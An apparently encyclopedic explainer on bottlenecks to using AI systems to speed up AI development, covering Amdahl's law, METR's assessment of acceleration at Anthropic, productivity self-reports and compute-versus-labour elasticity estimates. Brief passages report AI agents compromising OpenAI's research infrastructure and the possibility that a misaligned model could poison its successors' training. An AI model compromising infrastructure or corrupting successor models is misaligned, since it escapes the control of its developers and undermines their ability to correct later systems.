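# Bottlenecks to using earlier AI systems to accelerate AI development

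## How earlier AI systems help build later ones

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training. Training adjusts the billions of numbers in the model little by little until it does better at some task. For the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, the starting task is to predict the next word of a text. Models develop sophisticated abilities from this task, according to a discussion paper from the UK government.

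Each generation of models tends to be better at programming than the one before. Building a model largely consists of writing and running programs, so developers now give much of that work to the models they already have. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025.

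In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In 2026, AI systems and people share the work of building better models. The *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November describes AI systems that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. Even so, models are improving faster than before. The evaluation group METR estimates that the rate of improvement at Anthropic has roughly doubled, according to a summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building their own successors).

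### From an idea to a released model

AI researchers always have more ideas that might improve a new model, such as a different mix of training text or a change to the model's internal structure, than they have chips to test them on. Earlier models can help them choose which ideas to test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points to work in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would perform better, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

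People still mostly decide what to work on. Anthropic tested whether models could choose better next steps than its own researchers. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of April 2026 won 64% of the time, but the test favoured the models because Anthropic had picked moments at which the human choice was poor. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

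The next step is the experiment, a training or test run to find out whether the idea works. (A training run is one stretch of training from start to finish, on anything from a single chip to many thousands.) Researchers begin with small models because these need little compute, the processing work that AI chips do, which developers measure in operations, chip-hours or money. Earlier models probably save people the most time at this stage. A coding agent, a model that can edit files, run programs and react to the results, can write the code for an experiment, start it, and fix it if it crashes. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a set of internal measurements, the company's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August. They were also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting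 in January 2025, but its supply of compute had grown a lot too, so agents don't account for the whole increase.

AI agents are better at such work when someone has clearly defined the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to get the same result in less time. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so there is no reason to expect real training runs to get 52 times faster. Anthropic also gave a team of agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers.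 Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models the size Anthropic releases.

Promising results on small models can disappoint on larger ones, so developers scale up in stages, repeating an experiment on successively larger models. Each repetition uses more compute. AI agents help here mainly by keeping experiments running. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate. It found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours, which would normally have taken two or three days. At OpenAI, one of the teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments has stopped doing so.

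The ideas that survive go into the main training run, or pre-training, in which the new model learns from an enormous body of text. These runs can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Before the run, earlier models filter the text and write some of it themselves, which is called synthetic data. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of over sixty AI research tasks from the independent research group Epoch AI, describes the job of monitoring the run as catching problems as they emerge and fixing them. OpenAI's researchers now use agents for this job much more than they did in January. Agents that monitor a run can save days that a crash would have wasted, but they don't make the chips compute faster.

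After pre-training, a model can continue almost any text, but that does not yet make it useful. Developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In the latter, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Earlier models can supply the examples, the tasks and the scores. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop, mentions an employee of a leading AI company who was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practises and is scored. He could not have made that many by hand. The method suits programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer in moments, better than biology, where checking may require laboratory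 work.

Developers test models throughout this process. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare models. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, and counts the fix as successful if it passes the project's own tests. Earlier models help write benchmarks and grade the answers. People then decide whether to release the model, and they can also halt its development. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

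Real projects are messier than this sequence, and Epoch AI warns that even dividing training into pre-training and later training is too simple. Before releasing a new model to the public, companies often use it to help develop its successor.

### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

A bottleneck is a step or input that limits the pace of the whole process however fast the other steps become. Computer engineers have a formula for the effect, Amdahl's law, which bears the name of the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Suppose that a process takes one unit of time, that AI makes a share p of it s times faster, and that the rest takes as long as before. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, so the speed-up of the whole is

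S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 60 days' worth of steps in a 100-day development cycle ten times faster, those 60 days shrink to 6, the other 40 stay the same, and the cycle takes 46 days, which is about 2.2 times faster. If AI did the same steps instantly, the cycle would still take 40 days, a speed-up of 2.5 times. A tenfold speed-up of those steps therefore achieves most of the possible gain, and even much better agents would add little more. Speeding up a larger share of the cycle helps much more. If the tenfold speed-up covered 80 of the 100 days, the cycle would take 28 days, about 3.6 times faster than the original.

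The p in the formula is a share of calendar time, so it can't be read off the companies' own figures. A three-month training run takes three months even if it needs very little of anyone's attention. The 80% figure for Claude at Anthropic is a share of code. Another Anthropic figure, cited by Chan, Winter and colleagues, is a share of work. AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

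The example also shows why bottlenecks seem to appear suddenly. The 40 slow days made up 40% of the old cycle and make up 87% of the new one, even though they haven't changed. Anthropic saw this effect itself when Claude began producing so much code that the people reviewing it became the new bottleneck.

### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law holds for a fixed sequence of steps, which AI research doesn't have, partly because developers can rearrange the steps. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. The restricted work was delayed, but researchers moved enough other work onto the freed chips to offset about 85% of the drop.

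Developers can also do a slow step less often. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest improving the same model repeatedly after pre-training, so that each round of progress doesn't need a new long run. Better predictions from small experiments would make some large ones unnecessary, and researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. How far this can go is unclear, because a small experiment may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. The relevant economic measure is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as compute.

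Developers can also replace a slow step with a faster one. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes to its code. When the company examined past incidents on its claude.ai website, it found that this review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. The automated reviewer therefore helps human reviewers, but it would have missed too many of those bugs to replace human review.

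The share p can also grow. If each model generation can take over steps that the last one could not, a current bottleneck may be gone by next year, and AI-made improvements could keep raising the pace of further improvement. People who expect very fast progress have this self-sustaining acceleration in mind. But the formula can also be too optimistic. New kinds of work that only people can do may keep appearing, or each improvement may take more research than the one before, so that speeding up research doesn't speed up progress. At their workshop in July 2025, Toner and colleagues found experts on both sides and little prospect of evidence that would settle the question in advance. One participant saw a lasting bottleneck where another saw a gap that better software tools would soon close.

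### Chips, robots and inherited faults

The most familiar limit is compute, together with the electricity that the chips need. Agents that produce ideas and code faster lengthen the queue of experiments waiting for chips, and the agents need chips to run on too. OpenAI expects that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. How much compute limits progress depends heavily on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, Chan, Winter and colleagues write, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. If small experiments are enough, the same chips can run many more of them.

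Robotics adds a different kind of delay, because a robot policy, the trained model that turns a robot's camera images and instructions into movements, eventually has to be tested on a real robot. Each trial lasts as long as the physical task, such as picking up a cup, and the robot can break the cup or itself. The result of one trial also often determines what the next should be. Simulation, in which a computer imitates the robot and its surroundings, can replace many of these trials. How many it can replace depends on how closely it matches the real world, which has to be checked with real trials.

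The time lost to faults that pass from one model to the next is harder to put into a formula. An earlier model that writes the training data, scores the answers and programs the tests can pass its mistakes to its successor, and the more of this work it does, the more it shapes later models. Anthropic considers it possible that today's rare cases of misalignment (model behaviour that conflicts with what developers intended) could compound over generations, becoming more frequent and less well understood. Chan, Winter and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. Even an accidental fault slows development, since people have to look for it, and if they find it only after the main training run, they may have to repeat months of training.

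## Anthropic in 2026: how much AI has sped up one laboratory

METR, which estimated that Anthropic's rate of improvement has roughly doubled, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it studied how fast the company's models were improving and how much of the change was due to AI. It published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

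METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and went through internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free. Some of the data came from models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither tried those models nor asked to.

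Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that a program or another model can grade. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### How the capability index works

No single benchmark can track several years of progress, because early models fail almost all of its tasks and later ones pass almost all of them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

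score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models can therefore have a place on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests.

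METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, to compare how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, it got ratios from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

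The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that AECI underestimated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent gains look larger than they were. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.4 may be too low.

Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that its models score close to the maximum. Suppose a = 1 and a model's capability rises by one unit. Its score would rise from 50% to 73%, but from 98% to only 99.3%, and a few faulty questions can hide a difference that small. Anthropic notes that the highest achievable score on many benchmarks is below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or unsolvable. The index is therefore least precise for the newest models, which the estimate of recent progress depends on.

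A single large jump can also look like a faster trend. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best models gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above that trend line, about five months ahead of schedule, but Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1 point above the line. Mowshowitz writes that, from the released models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a one-time step and that the pace had not otherwise changed. Newer internal models make that argument much weaker, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later increase look bigger.

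### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR "confidently" ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, that means AI added 0.8 and other causes 0.2. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

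Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. New training methods can also raise the pace, whether people or AI write the code. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first reasoning models came out in 2024, during METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone can't explain a further rise after October 2025, though a later advance of the same kind could.

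In the interviews, one researcher said that writing the code for an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never seemed worth the trouble. With AI's help, people now test far more ideas. So far, AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

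Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public index. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations".

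METR disclosed two other problems with the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team also received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. The person declined the offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

### Eight times as much code

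Measures of daily work at Anthropic suggest gains much larger than a doubling, but Claude's share of the code can overstate how much work it saves. The company's leaders put that share at 90% or more. The figure for merged code is lower, at just over 80%, because it leaves out scripts and experimental code. If an engineer spends a morning deciding what a program should do and Claude then writes all of it in ten minutes, the code is 100% AI-written, but the engineer has saved only the time that writing it would have taken.

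Anthropic's engineers merged about the same number of lines of code per day from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, they were merging eight times as many. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for labour uplift, the number of times more research work people get done with AI help than without it. (Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.) He treated a researcher's output as a product of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If coding used to take a share β of the researcher's time, code output grows M times and the rest stays the same, the uplift is

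U = M^β

With half the time spent on coding and eight times as much code, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Under Amdahl's law, U could be at most 2, because the law assumes that every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In Kwa's formula, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. For example, a researcher might test five versions of an idea and spend less time deciding which is best.

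The result depends little on how easily code can replace other work, which matters because nobody has measured this. If code is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would have moved most of their time away from coding, and AI would need to have made them about 23 times faster at it for code output to rise eightfold. If code is a very good substitute, with an elasticity of 3, they would code almost all day, and AI would need to have made them only about 4 times faster. The uplift is about 2.8 in the first case and 3.1 in the second. With no substitution at all, code output could at most have doubled, so Kwa concludes that coding and other research are not strict complements.

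All of this assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and adjusting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the company's real output has grown about 4.4 times, and the uplift is close to 2.

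People also use AI to write code that they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web interface for watching long agent runs, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. Some of this work is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But this shouldn't be counted as four years saved, because Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job.

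Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Help with other parts of research would raise that figure. The laboratory's overall pace rises by less than the uplift because it also depends on compute.

Claude also needs less supervision than before. In May 2026 it succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that staff gave it, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Success means that Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. However, another copy of Claude judges this, and the score can change because staff assign different work. The score also doesn't measure whether the tasks were worth doing.

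### Why people misjudge their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times. Anthropic found this plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

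Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes what a true fourfold uplift would mean. Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but did all their work four times as fast, including their meetings and their thinking. The post considers this very unlikely.

By October the numbers were even higher. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. People who get the most from AI may have been more likely to vote, and voters may have been thinking of the tasks where it helps them most.

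Even an accurate answer about speed would not measure the value of the work, which increases less than speed does if AI helps mainly with minor tasks. In METR's own survey (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times faster, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times.

People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower on average. They also wrote more lines of code on the AI tasks, so neither the amount of code nor their own impressions showed the slowdown.

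The slowdown finding is out of date because models have improved enormously since then. Kwa also attributes part of the misjudgement to inexperience with AI, and Anthropic's staff are experienced with it. But nobody has shown that people have become good at estimating their own gains. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time that it was slowing down the developers in the trial. They estimated that it made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026 and expected 2.5 times a year later.

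METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data on how AI speeds up developers. AI was helping by then, but METR could not measure by how much because, as Kwa explains, developers no longer wanted to work without it. A randomised trial needs people to do some tasks without AI. If they refuse, or hold back the tasks for which they most want it, the trial is left with the tasks where AI helps least and underestimates the benefit. So the best method for checking self-reports stopped working just as the reported gains became very large.

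### People who review the code

Engineers spend some of the time they save by not writing code on checking it. If an engineer spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024, eight times as much code would take a full working day at the same pace. Anthropic expects reviewing to become a bigger bottleneck once Claude's code is as good as human code, because people will then stop writing code and only review it. If they can't read code as fast as Claude produces it, reviewing will limit how fast the company can build.

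Better code would ease the problem, since reviewers would find fewer faults to send back. In late 2025, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own, but by May 2026 many considered it about equal. The automated reviewer also does some of the checking. The company could let people read less of the code, but Kwa warns that code may become bloated when researchers have no time to read it. Anyone working on it later would need more time to understand it.

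Anthropic says that its employees now also produce far more ideas, initiatives and tools than the company can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them. The increase in code is straining services outside the company too. GitHub, a website that stores much of the world's software, received about a billion code changes in all of 2025, and by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week.

None of this has stopped the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters more for forecasts than the rest of METR's assessment, but it is one of the hardest to evaluate because Anthropic redacted the details. Even if review is slowing the company considerably, it could still have room to speed up.

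### What Anthropic told the public

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR agreed, mainly because of later evidence that included its own tests of the model, but found the evidence Anthropic had given inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating it fully.

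METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company.

In April, Anthropic wrote that the speedup from AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, and that AI helped mostly with engineering, not research judgement. In August it told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version of the August report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from one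 of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it when capabilities progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning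 threshold.

Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. In its stock market listing documents, it stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. The public numbers are inconclusive, because the policy compares today's progress with the fastest sustained rate of the past, and METR's baseline may include an unusually slow period. McCandlish agrees with much of METR's assessment but finds the speed-up hard to quantify exactly.

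## OpenAI's computing budget: can more research labour replace experiments?

If researchers work faster, how much research as a whole speeds up depends on how many chips a company sets aside for experiments, and on whether better thinking can make up for a shortage of chips.

Outsiders can estimate OpenAI's compute spending because the company rents its chips and the press has reported parts of the bill. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users). Only about $500 million of the R&D compute spending went on the final training runs for released models. The other $4.5 billion, about two thirds of total compute spending, went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Outsiders don't know how much of that went on experiments alone.

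Epoch AI reached the $500 million figure by estimating the cost of each released model. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips ran for three to five and a half months. For example, renting 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would have cost about $346 million.

The $5 billion is less certain. OpenAI showed the figures to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. They include $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI spreads the cost of research compute over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion for research.

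*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts when they listed their shares. Final training runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. A company behind the frontier can copy what already works, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's is too close to OpenAI's to support it.

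These are shares of spending, and a dollar spent on experiments yields less computing than a dollar spent on long training runs, because chips sit idle between experiments, after crashes and while someone looks for a bug. Agents that keep experiments running therefore replace some compute with labour quite directly.

OpenAI's reported cloud spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 split at roughly half R&D and half inference, a larger share for inference than the year before. The R&D share may have been somewhat above half. TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2025 went to Microsoft alone, though some of that may have paid for things other than chips. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50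 billion on compute.

According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. In the first half of 2026, its compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That figure covers both research and serving users, so it doesn't show how much more Anthropic now spends on experiments.

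### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe trade-offs like this one with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. The usual choice for AI research is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. If K is the compute available for research and L is research labour, then research effort F is

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

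where γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, F = K^γ × L^(1−γ), which they call the Cobb-Douglas function. Kwa used the same function for code and other research work.

The elasticity, σ, measures how strongly a company that minimises costs changes its mix of labour and compute when their relative price changes. If σ is 2 and labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, the company raises its ratio of compute to labour by about 2%. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the amount of compute limits research effort however much labour the company adds.

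Suppose that compute and labour have equal weights and both start at 1. With σ = 0.5 the formula becomes F = 2/(1/K + 1/L). If labour rises to 10 and compute stays at 1, effort rises to 2/1.1, or about 1.8. With infinite labour it would reach 2. The same calculation for other values gives:

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | none |
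| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whether σ is 0.7 or 1 makes little difference to effort if labour grows tenfold, but a sevenfold difference if it grows a thousandfold. A thousandfold increase is plausible because leading companies employ thousands of researchers, and Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

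But those AI researchers would also need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats compute for experiments, for running AI systems and for training as separate inputs, any of which could become the bottleneck. If a company got ten times the labour by taking half the chips away from experiments, effort at σ = 1 would rise by a factor of 2.2, compared with 3.2 if experiments kept all their chips.

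The table also assumes that compute stays fixed, which isn't true of any leading company. Kwa calculates that if compute triples every year and has a weight of 0.45, research effort grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year even with no increase in labour. If compute is the bottleneck, the pace of research would therefore depend on the supply of chips, which is growing fast.

### Two estimates from the same data

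Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from what AI companies had actually bought. They collected headcounts, wages, training compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. If companies choose the cheapest mix of people and compute, then

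ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. On a graph of these logarithms, σ is the slope of the line. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that σ came out at 2.58. By this estimate, labour and compute are good substitutes.

But the equation counts every operation as equally useful. An experiment that was large in 2016 is tiny next to a modern model and may say little about how to train one. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

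E = x × K_research/K_training

Here x depends on how small a reliable test can be. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives the right answer, x is 1,000. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

The two results differ because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of an operation halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment at 1% of that run's size costs five times as much. The companies kept paying for these experiments, and compute took a growing share of their spending. If researchers could easily have replaced the experiments, we would expect the companies to have spent a larger share on researchers instead.

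Random error can't explain the gap between the two estimates. Even with a generous allowance for mistakes in the data, the estimate for raw compute stays above about 1.3 and the estimate for near-frontier experiments stays below about 0.7. Whether more research labour can replace experiments depends on which model is right, and one assumption about the data makes that very hard to tell.

### The assumed ratio of research to training

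Whitfill and Wu had estimates of training compute but not of research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in every year. The ratio comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site, on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Whitfill and Wu call research compute their coarsest variable.

The number of near-frontier experiments depends on exactly this ratio, so the assumption makes it the same for OpenAI in 2016 as for DeepSeek in 2024. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. The algebra shows how serious the problem is. Their equation for near-frontier experiments is

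ln(K_research/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1−σ) × ln(K_training)

If research compute is always a third of training compute, training compute appears on both sides of the equation. A regression, which finds the best-fitting σ, then gives the same answer as one that leaves out research compute and estimates how headcount changed with relative prices at a given level of training compute. The result of about zero therefore contains no information about how many experiments anyone ran. The equation accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, but this is partly because it uses training compute to predict itself.

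Defining research compute as a third of training compute also weakens an argument against the raw-compute model. Whitfill and Wu point out that if that model were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change σ, and σ fell enormously. But under that definition, σ could easily have fallen that far whichever model was right.

OpenAI's spending figures fit several ratios. The reported $1 billion for research and $3 billion for training give 1 to 3. If research really cost $2 billion, as Epoch AI guessed, the ratio is 2 to 3. And if training means only the final runs, it is $4.5 billion to $500 million, or 9 to 1, which is 27 times the figure that Whitfill and Wu used. On this last definition, the shares that Denain and Wu found work out at about 7 to 1 for Z.ai and 3.4 to 1 for MiniMax. (Cheryl Wu co-wrote both papers.)

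An error in the ratio doesn't bias the estimate of σ if it is the same factor every year, because the constant absorbs it. Whitfill and Wu gave each company its own constant, so lasting differences between companies don't bias the estimate either. The estimate is biased if the ratio changes over time within a company, as it probably has at OpenAI. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to at least $8 billion in 2025. That change came just after the period Whitfill and Wu studied, but they had no evidence that the ratio was steadier before.

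The estimate of 2.58 has problems too. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. More importantly, companies bought more chips partly because they had learned that larger models work better and because investors were giving them more money. The regression would attribute much of this extra buying to cheaper compute and so overestimate σ.

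I would give a little weight to 2.58 and almost none to zero.

Better evidence would have to come from the companies' own records of how much compute they used for research each year. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring developers to report how far compute limits their progress.

### Epoch AI and Forethought on the compute bottleneck

Without a good measurement of how well research labour can replace experiments, people have argued over what AI research resembles. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates. One explanation is that better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas, some of which make software more efficient. In that case, software progress would become harder if the supply of compute stopped growing. But both could also have improved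 together for other reasons, such as growing investment in each.

Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital, such as machines and buildings, in US manufacturing. In another post, Epoch AI argues that if AI research were similar, a feedback loop that improved only software would die out before efficiency had risen tenfold. It acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself.

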